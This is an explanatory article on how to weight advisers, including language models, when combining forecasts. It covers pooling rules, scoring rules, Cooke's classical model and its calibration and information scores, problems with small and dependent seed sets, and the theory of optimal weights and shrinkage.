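# Weighting Experts by Track Record When AI Combines Their Advice

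## The problem of deciding whose advice counts

Forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling, combines several answers to one question into a single answer. The answers may come from people, statistical models or AI systems. The aggregator (the person, formula or AI system that combines them) can weight all advisers equally, favour those with the best credentials, or weight each by past performance. Statisticians have studied these options since the 1960s.

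Suppose a town's warning system must publish one probability that the river will flood the streets this week, and five advisers give it five different figures. The numbers below are invented.

| Adviser | Forecast | Equal weights | Status weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, head of the national institute | 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B, professor | 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
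| C, consultant | 30% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| D, river engineer | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| E, local gauge keeper | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Combined forecast** | | **40%** | **27%** | **55%** |

Equal weights count every adviser the same. Status weights are based on credentials, seniority, citations, or ratings that advisers give themselves or each other. Performance weights are based on the advisers' scores on earlier questions, and in this example the two least distinguished people have the best records. If the town evacuates at 50%, people leave their homes only under the performance weights, but if it evacuates at 35%, they also leave under the equal weights.

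The mathematician Roger Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Cooke has an interest in this claim because he developed the classical model, a widely used method of performance weighting, so the claim needs support from independent tests.

### Why averaging helps

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example with two judges. If the true value is 100 and the judges guess 110 and 120, they miss by 10 and 20. Picking one of them at random gives an expected error of 15. Averaging their guesses gives 115, which also misses by 15, so averaging does no better. If the second judge guesses 80 instead, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, but the average is 95, and the error falls to 5.

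The difference is that 110 and 80 lie on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll named this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). They also found that many people don't see its value and believe that the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the average judge.

Averaging two estimates can reduce error even when they rarely bracket the truth. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Estimates from two different students bracketed the true date in only 17.6% of cases, yet averaging them cut the error by about 7%. A second estimate that draws on the same knowledge helps very little. When students answered the same question twice, their two answers bracketed the truth 7.9% of the time, and averaging them cut the error by only 0.3%.

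A fairly inaccurate adviser can still improve a combined estimate. If the truth is 100 and the first adviser estimates 110, averaging in a second estimate brings the result closer to the truth whenever that estimate is between 70 and 110. The second adviser can be almost three times as far off as the first and still help, if their error is in the opposite direction. So ranking advisers by accuracy is not enough to decide how much weight each should get.

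Averaging fails when advisers make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that many people may now privately consult the same AI system before giving their own view, so advisers who never spoke to one another could make the same mistake.

### Pooling rules

The combined forecasts in the table come from a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, the combined forecast is (10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 80) / 5 = 40%.

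A log-odds pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities. The aggregator converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes the natural logarithm. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, while a forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. The five advisers' log-odds are −2.20, −1.39, −0.85, 0.41 and 1.39. Their plain average is −0.53, which converts back to a probability of 37%.

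The median takes the middle forecast and ignores how far away the others are. Here it is 30%.

These three results are fairly close, but they diverge when an adviser is nearly certain. If adviser E moves from 80% to 99%, the median stays at 30%, the linear pool rises to 44%, and the log-odds pool jumps from 37% to 53%. Whether that jump is desirable depends on what E knows. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example where it clearly is. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. A linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98%, even though the two searches together make the other beds very unlikely. The logarithmic pool, which is the log-odds rule extended to several outcomes, puts the third bed at 94.6%.

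The same sensitivity is dangerous when a nearly certain adviser is merely overconfident. A single adviser who says 0% pulls the log-odds pool to zero, whatever the others say, unless one of them says 100%. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) tie the choice between pools to what the user cares about. They show that the linear pool goes naturally with a quadratic measure of error, under which 1% and 0.1% are nearly the same forecast, while the logarithmic pool goes with a logarithmic measure, under which they are far apart.

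The evidence is mixed on whether linear or logarithmic pooling works better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling has typically done better on real data. But Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found the opposite for a crowd of 15 language models, where the plain average beat both the median and the log-odds average.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

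If the river floods, the performance-weighted forecast of 55% scores 0.20, the equal-weight forecast 0.36 and the status-weighted forecast 0.53. If it stays within its banks, the order reverses, and the scores are 0.30, 0.16 and 0.07 respectively. One flood or one dry week is therefore almost no evidence of which weights were right, so a fair comparison requires many questions.

The Brier score also shows the effect of averaging. The five advisers' individual scores average 0.428 if the river floods and 0.228 if it does not, while their equal-weight pool scores 0.36 and 0.16. The pool's score is better by 0.068 in both cases because the gap equals the variance of the five forecasts. This follows from arithmetic alone and would hold even if the five were guessing wildly, so Douven warns that it cannot show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate.

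Beating the average member is a low bar. Douven gave the 15 models 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The plain average scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% to every question. Weights that Douven fitted on 160 earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster might say 20% on 60 occasions and 70% on 40. If the event happens 15 times in the first group (25%) and 24 times in the second (60%), the gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points. Weighting these by group size gives an average calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

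Good calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast. Suppose 30 of 100 storms flood a town. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of flooding every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but these forecasts don't help the town tell which storms are dangerous. A second forecaster says 90% before each of the 30 floods and 10% before each of the other storms. This forecaster's calibration is off by 10 points, since the true rates were 100% and 0%, but their Brier score is 0.01.

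### Testing weights on fresh questions

To compute performance weights, an analyst needs seed questions, which come from the advisers' field and have answers the analyst knows or will learn. The target question is the one somebody wants advice on. An in-sample test scores the weights on the same questions used to compute them, while an out-of-sample test uses different questions.

In-sample results, which come from the same questions used to set the weights, overstate how accurate the weights are. If a computer searches for the weights with the lowest Brier score on a set of questions, equal weights are among its options, so the weights it finds can't do worse than equal weights on those questions. Formulas that weight advisers by past accuracy can do worse, but their in-sample results also tend to be too favorable, because past accuracy reflects luck as well as skill. If 20 advisers answer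 four yes-or-no seed questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them gets all four right is about 72%. A scheme that gives that adviser all the weight would be perfect in-sample but right only half the time on later questions.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, guarded against this by splitting their questions at random, setting weights on one half and scoring them on the other. They asked whether two weaker language models could together match the strongest model in their comparison group. With fitted weights in a linear pool, 28% of 1,121 pairs did so, against 6% with a simple average. (Their fitted weights need not add up to one, so they can also shift all the forecasts up or down, and part of the gain may come from that.)

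The headline result, success in 11 of 16 groups, is weaker than it sounds, because a group counted as a success if at least one pair, out of about 70 on average, came out ahead on the test half. Although the weights passed an out-of-sample test, the choice of pair did not, so somebody choosing a pair in advance would not have known which one to pick.

A random split also uses the outcomes of later questions to set weights for earlier ones, which no working system can do because those outcomes aren't yet known. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) instead replayed their questions in date order and set each weight using only the outcomes available at that point.

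With few seed questions, even an honest test is unreliable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the weights from 13 questions, repeating this for all 560 ways of leaving three out. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were left out.

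### What the combined answer is for

Studies of weighting often mix conflicting aims. The user may want a good point estimate of a quantity, a good probability that something is true, or a range that accurately reflects the uncertainty.

Cooke and colleagues give an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella, each giving a middle estimate and a range. The correct answer was 200, but the average of the middle estimates was 533. When the analysts instead merged the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200 with either equal weights or performance weights. The improvement came from merging the distributions and had little to do with the weights.

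The pattern holds more widely in their data. Merging experts' distributions with equal weights gave predictions 46% closer to the truth than averaging their middle estimates did, and weighting by performance raised that to 65%, though the 65% figure is apparently in-sample. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should not average experts' point estimates at all, because some experts miss by such enormous factors that adding more experts makes the average worse.

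Combining ranges needs separate care. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the answer from 0 to 11, which better reflects what they know.

A weighting scheme can do better on one measure and worse on another. In out-of-sample tests on 49 expert panels, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights gave more concentrated distributions than equal weights, but fitted the outcomes somewhat less well, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, where higher is better. In Douven's experiment, a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, had a better Brier score than a small neural network (0.241 against 0.264), but the network was more often on the right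 side of 50% (61% of cases against 57%).

### Where AI does the combining

In the simplest case, a program puts one question to an ensemble of several language models and merges their replies. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker model with uncorrelated errors can add more to such an ensemble than a stronger but redundant one. Membership also matters a great deal, because leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest on Metaculus between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. A team of the top ten bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

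Other systems merge a model's forecast with an existing outside forecast. In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, a prediction market gives a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, and a language model says 55%. If the model gets a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 70 − 0.2 × 15 = 67%. Across 4,974 resolved questions, their best single model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the outside forecast, but combining the two still improved on the outside forecast by 3.35%. A system that used only the more accurate source would have missed that gain.

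Most of those outside forecasts were human judgments, from markets on 2,941 questions and from forecasting crowds on 1,513, so the program was also setting how much weight to give groups of people. It blended each source's own weights with a common set, which counted for more when the source's record was short. The source's own history made up one-sixth of the blend after 10 resolved questions and half after 50. A chatbot asked to reconcile three doctors' opinions usually has no such record, so it has to rely on equal weights, the doctors' titles, or its own reading of their arguments.

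## How the classical model turns test answers into weights

Experts who advise on rare or one-off questions, such as how much the ice sheets will add to sea level, seldom have a scored record. The classical model creates one by testing them on seed questions, which they answer along with the target questions. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) allows an "expert" to be a person, a computer program or a mix of the two, so the same steps can be applied to language models.

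### Choosing seed questions

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so the choice of seeds matters a lot. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) rank the types of seed question and put first those from the experts' own field whose answers will appear soon after the session. For example, if experts meet in November to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the analyst can also ask them about recent vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December.

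If no such report is due, the analyst can use existing data that the experts haven't seen, or forthcoming data from a neighbouring field. As a last resort, the analyst can use existing data from a neighbouring field. For example, analysts studying a parasite in a new species of oyster had no data on that pairing, so they asked the experts about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

Hanea and Nane add that seeds should make experts reason about uncertainty rather than recall facts. Seeds should also have the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other.

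Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions. They say this advice comes from experience rather than research on how quickly experts tire.

### Asking for three numbers

For each question, the expert gives three values, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. These are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An engineer asked for next year's highest river level might answer 2, 3 and 5 metres. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

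Some quantities fit this format badly. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only smaller whole number is zero, but giving zero as the 5% quantile would imply a 1-in-20 chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. They recommend practice questions before the test because many experts find it hard to express uncertainty this way.

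### The calibration score

Once the answers are known, the analyst counts how many of them fell into each of the expert's four bins. Let N be the number of seeds, s₁ to s₄ the observed shares in the bins, and p₁ to p₄ the stated probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The test statistic is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The sum in brackets is the relative information of the observed shares with respect to the stated ones, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

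If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as T. This is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, so a higher score is better.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. For A, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four bins. This gives

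T = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 0.89

and a calibration score of 0.83. For B, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. B's ranges were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time but missed it on six questions out of ten, so B is overconfident. B's T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018. The table adds two other patterns for comparison.

| True answers in the four bins | Answers outside the 90% range | T | Calibration score |
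|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 6 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

A's score of 0.83 is the highest that anyone can get with ten seeds. A perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin, so a score of 1 takes at least 20 seeds.

### The information score

An expert could be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% on each side. An expert with nothing to contribute would spread the probability evenly over this interval. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the interval that the expert's four bins take up, the information on that question is

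I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The information score is the average of I over the seeds. When the experts' answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the intervals on a logarithmic scale.

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an I of 0.55. Halving the range to 40, 50 and 60 raises I to about 1.15. But Hanea and Nane show that I depends on more than the width of the range. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also give about 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

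The score doesn't measure accuracy, so experts can raise it just by narrowing their ranges. It also depends on the rest of the panel, since one extreme answer widens the interval and raises everyone else's score.

### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's unscaled weight:

w = C × I if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

Here α is a cut-off that excludes badly calibrated experts. Dividing each w by the panel's total makes the weights add up to one.

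Suppose α is low enough to include both A and B, and their information scores are 1 and 2. Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.83 for A and 0.0036 for B, so A gets 99.6% of the weight and B gets 0.4%. B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A to get the same weight. In practice, information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, according to Cooke. He designed the scores this way so that experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

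The calibration score separates experts sharply because it is a p-value, which shrinks roughly exponentially as T grows. In the table, the score falls by a factor of 8 from two misses to four, 56 from four to six, and about 350 from six to eight. The information score changes much more slowly because it is an average of logarithms.

A large gap between A and B is reasonable, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss six or more times out of ten only about once in 6,800 tests. But a p-value measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, not how bad their forecasts are. If A and B answered 20 questions with the same proportions in each bin, their scores would be 0.62 and 0.0000014. The ratio would rise from about 460 to about 450,000, although neither expert had become better or worse.

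The last step combines the experts' distributions for each target question in a linear pool. Suppose A puts the chance that a quantity exceeds 70 at 5%, and B puts it at 95%. Equal weights give 50%, while the performance weights give 0.996 × 5% + 0.004 × 95%, or about 5.4%, which is close to A's estimate alone.

### Optimised, non-optimised and item weights

The theory behind the method requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't specify its value. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits the decision analyst Simon French with the idea of choosing the cut-off that gives the pool the best score. To find it, an analyst first pools all the experts, then drops the one with the lowest calibration score and pools the rest, and so on until only the best-calibrated expert is left. The analyst scores each pool's calibration and information on the seeds, as if it were another expert, and keeps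 the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of the two scores. The resulting optimised weights typically go to only one or two experts.

Non-optimised weights use a cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight. Willy Aspinall, who has run many expert panels, prefers these. Cooke thinks they don't quite fit the theory but says they have worked well in practice. A compromise is to include everyone whose calibration score is above a fixed level, such as 0.05 or 0.01.

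A computer could instead search for whatever weights give the pool the highest score. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. They would seem arbitrary, and experts might be tempted to distort their answers to get the outcome they wanted.

The analyst must also choose between global and item weights. Global weights use each expert's average information score, so they are the same for every question. Item weights use the same calibration score but replace the average with the expert's information score on the question at hand. Suppose two experts have identical scores overall and therefore equal global weights. On one question, the first answers 40, 50 and 60 and the second answers 30, 50 and 70. With item weights, the first gets 68% of the weight on that question.

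Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on questions where they know less, provided they recognise this. Hanea and Nane examined 74 professional studies and found that item weights had a higher combined score than global weights in only 41% of them. That comparison was in-sample, meaning it used the same questions that set the weights.

An expert with zero weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the interval for each question. In one ice-sheet study, the optimised pool gave weight to only two experts. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

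The formula scores each expert separately, so it doesn't account for correlated errors. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts each scored 0.928, the highest calibration score possible with 13 seeds. The three experts pooled together scored lower than each did alone. Removing one expert, whose medians had a correlation of 0.55 with another expert's, restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect the correlation caused the lower score, but they don't know exactly how.

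### The dispute over proper scoring

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The Brier score has this property for each forecast. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the classical model also gives experts a reason to be honest about each variable.

The calibration score doesn't reward honesty on single questions. It uses only the totals in the four bins, which an expert can manipulate. With 20 seeds, an expert could give absurdly wide ranges on 18, setting the median far too high on nine and far too low on the other nine. For the last two, the expert could give one range that is certainly too high and one that is certainly too low. The counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, which earns a perfect calibration score without a single honest answer. An analyst would probably notice this,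 but could miss a milder version.

Cooke replies that his theory scores an expert's average probabilities over the whole set of seeds. With a cut-off above zero, the product of the calibration and information scores is asymptotically strictly proper: as the number of seeds grows, experts get their best expected score only by giving quantiles that match their true beliefs on average. The proof assumes that the expert regards the seeds as independent. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it doesn't rule out the trick above. It also holds only for large numbers of seeds, and ten is very few.

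Cooke also argues that scoring each item separately rewards honesty, which is different from quality. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) illustrates this with 100 coin tosses. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each toss, however it lands. Their total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were wrong and would bring a calibration score almost to zero.

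Their second example has two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 of the days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each level below 50% and 99% of the days at each level above. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong but get a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1).

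For many decisions, the second forecaster's figures are the better guide, although Cooke warns against basing decisions on them. Somebody who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would carry it on 500 days with either forecaster, but would get wet on 125 days with the first and only 5 with the second. The second forecaster does at least as well at any other threshold.

The first forecaster is better for people who need the probabilities themselves. An insurer covering the 500 days with forecasts below 50% would expect 125 claims from either set of forecasts. The first forecaster's days would produce that many, but the second's would produce only 5. Cooke's argument is therefore strongest for risk analysis, where the probabilities feed into further calculations.

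Nane and Cooke also tried an alternative based on the continuous ranked probability score, a strictly proper rule that compares a whole distribution with the outcome. They used the percentile of the expert's distribution at which each true answer fell to get an exact p-value, even with few seeds. But this version treats the 40th and 60th percentiles alike, so an expert who always guesses slightly too high can score the same as one whose errors go both ways.

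*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of calibration on data from 49 panels. It found that one of them, the continuous ranked probability score, fails to detect important biases. By the other four measures, performance weights gave better calibration than equal weights.

### Small sets of seeds

With ten seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert would average half an answer in each outer bin. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test requires at least five expected answers per bin, and even the relaxed version requires one. When Hanea and Nane simulated T for ten seeds, its distribution was quite far from the chi-square curve the score relies on.

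A single answer can therefore change the weights a lot. If one true answer had fallen below A's 5% quantile instead of just above A's median, the counts would have been 2, 4, 3 and 1, and A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke reports that removing one of ten seeds often changes a pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

An expert can even score lower for being exactly right. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten seeds, except that four of the first expert's medians matched the true values exactly. A true value that equals the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so the first expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1. That expert scored 0.39, while the second scored 0.83.

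Hanea and Nane advise analysts to treat any score above about 0.05 as good and to give little importance to differences between good scores. But the weights depend on those differences. If these two experts had equal information scores, the second would get 68% of the weight. Cooke defends using ten seeds as a compromise that avoids overburdening experts, arguing that the differences within real panels are usually large. That is a good reason to trust the method when it rejects someone like B, but it doesn't justify how the method divides weight among well-calibrated experts.

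### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score also assumes that the seeds are independent. Calleo (2026) examined what happens when they aren't in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In one panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If an unexpected surge raised the numbers worldwide, many true answers would be above an expert's medians. The score would count these as separate errors, although the expert had missed only one development.

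Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and checked how often their scores fell below 0.05, which should happen about 5% of the time. With strongly dependent seeds, 14% of the experts scored below 0.05 when there were 10 seeds, 25% when there were 20 and 68% when there were 100. The results for 10 and 20 seeds are more relevant to real panels, since the 45 published studies that Calleo analysed used 7 to 21 seeds.

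Adding seeds makes the problem worse because the test treats each one as independent evidence. The 100 seeds in the simulation held only as much information as about 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can hold more information than about 15 independent seeds.

Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real panels. The last column of the table gives the range of estimates under different assumptions about how the seeds are related.

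| Panel | Seeds | Equivalent independent seeds | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

The ranges are wide because all the experts in a panel are compared against the same true answers. If most of those answers are higher than an expert expected, the expert may have been biased, or something unexpected may have raised many of the answers together. The data can't fully separate these explanations.

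The simplest correction is to replace N in the formula for T with the equivalent number of independent seeds, which existing software allows. This raises everyone's calibration score and makes the weights less extreme. In the oil panel, the uncorrected method gave all the weight to one expert, whose calibration score was only 0.011. A fuller correction, based on simulating dependent seeds, raised that score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. But under a different assumption about the dependence, the second expert again received no weight.

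Correcting the scores did not produce better forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the pools on 40 new questions. Pools weighted by the uncorrected scores did about as well as those weighted by the corrected scores, or slightly better. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but they still reduced the weight of the worst experts the most.

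The choice of cut-off mattered much more. Optimised weights gave almost all the influence to one or two experts, and their error ranged from 6% lower than that of equal weights to 1% higher. Non-optimised weights spread it over the equivalent of about three to five experts and had 14% to 19% less error than equal weights. Calleo built lasting differences in skill into these simulated panels, so the size of that advantage may not carry over to real experts. But these results are a reason to prefer non-optimised weights over optimised ones, at least with about 20 seeds.

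Dependent seeds can also distort out-of-sample tests of the method. If the same worldwide surge affected both the seeds that set the weights and the seeds that test them, an expert who happened to expect it would score well on both, even without lasting skill. Calleo therefore recommends keeping related seeds in the same group instead of splitting them at random.

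## What theory says about when unequal weights help

In Calleo's simulations, spreading weight over several experts gave smaller errors than concentrating it on one or two, even though some experts were better than others. A formula that J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969 helps explain why. Clemen notes in *Combining forecasts* (1989) that most forecasters treat their paper, along with Reid's studies from the same years, as the founding work on combining forecasts. One of Bates and Granger's examples, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits, combined two statistical models' predictions of the passenger miles flown in 1953.

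### The best weights for two advisers

Suppose two advisers estimate the same quantities and neither is biased, so their errors average zero. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances of their errors, which for unbiased advisers equal their average squared errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If the first adviser gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

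V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is lowest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and each adviser's best weight is inversely proportional to their error variance. With variances of 1 and 2, the better adviser should get two-thirds of the weight, and the combined variance is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. The better adviser alone has a variance of 1, so equal weights achieve three-quarters of the possible improvement over using that adviser alone. Small mistakes in the weights also raise the variance only slightly, and any weight between 50% and 83% on the better adviser does at least as well as equal weights.

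If two advisers' errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 9, the best weights are 90% and 10%, which give a combined variance of 0.9. Equal weights give 2.5, much worse than using the better adviser alone. In general, the plain average of two advisers with independent errors beats the better adviser only when the other's variance is less than three times as large.

Correlated errors can make the best weight negative. With variances of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the better adviser a weight of 1.18 and the weaker one −0.18, because the weaker adviser tends to make the same mistakes, but larger. If the better adviser says 103 and the weaker one says 105, the gap suggests that both are too high, so the combined estimate moves away from the weaker adviser, to 102.6. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that a weight turns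 negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.71 here. The best weights give a variance of 0.98, a tiny improvement on the 1 from using the better adviser alone. Equal weights give 1.32.

### The cost of estimating weights

The formula assumes the aggregator knows the variances and the correlation. In practice, the aggregator has to estimate them from scored answers, and a short record gives poor estimates. If errors follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from n answers has a relative standard error of √(2/n), or about 45% for 10 answers. If two advisers have true variances of 1 and 2, the worse one would look better in about 14% of such records.

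The table shows the resulting error variances on a new question. The last two columns use weights estimated from 10 answers, either with the full formula or with a simpler version that ignores the correlation.

| Error variances and correlation | Better adviser alone | Equal weights | Best weights, if known | Full formula, 10 answers | Ignoring correlation, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, correlation 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
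| 1 and 9, correlation 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2, correlation 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

In the first row, estimation error cancels the whole gain from the full formula. In the second, the advisers differ so much that even rough weights are far better than equal ones.

The problem grows with the number of advisers, because each new one adds a variance to estimate and a correlation with each of the others. With k advisers and n scored answers, estimating the full set of weights raises the error variance by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − k). For 10 advisers and 20 answers, the increase is 90%. Keeping it to 10% would take 100 answers.

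Economists have long found that simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than combinations using weights that should be optimal, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain it by treating the estimated weight as random. If that weight, w, is independent of the new forecasts, y₁ and y₂, estimating it adds var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the error variance. Equal weights add nothing because they are not estimated. When the weights and forecasts depend on the same data, the combination can also be biased, even if neither forecast is.

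They tested this by simulating a time series a million times and estimating the weights from 30 observations each time. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the full formula gave an error variance about 3% to 4% higher than equal weights. Ignoring the correlation brought the error variance close to that of equal weights. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of estimated weights beat equal weights, by about 15% in the most favourable case.

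In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman propose a test for whether a record is long enough to justify unequal weights. Their program looks for the most plausible set of biases, variances and correlations under which the simple average would win, then calculates how surprising the actual record would be under those values. In their example, two advisers with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.2 each made 10 judgments. The p-value was 0.34, which was too high to justify abandoning equal weights.

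That would often be the wrong choice. With those variances, equal weights give an error variance of 1.45, while weights estimated from 10 judgments give about 1.03 on average. The test is designed to favour the simple average, so a failed test doesn't show that equal weights are better.

Huang and colleagues also applied the test to forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. About 32 past judgments per forecaster were enough to trust optimal weights for inflation, and about 48 for unemployment. Real users would probably need more, because the analysis left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 and split the forecasts at random, so the weights could draw on later outcomes.

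Correcting the combined forecast, rather than the weights, can also improve accuracy. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* corrects for serial dependence, where one period's error helps predict the next. The correction made optimal-weight combinations competitive again after they had done poorly on new data.

### Shrinking the weights

An aggregator doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Shrinkage means moving the estimated weights part of the way towards a safer set, usually equal weights:

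final weight = a × estimated weight + (1 − a) × equal weight

When the experts' errors are independent with variances 1 and 2, equal weights and the full formula with 10 answers both give a mean squared error of 0.75. Weights halfway between the two give 0.71. Equal weighting always sets the more accurate expert's weight one-sixth too low, while the estimated weight is off by a random amount that is typically also about one-sixth. Averaging the two weights halves each of these errors, and because the errors are unrelated, their combined size is typically smaller than either original error.

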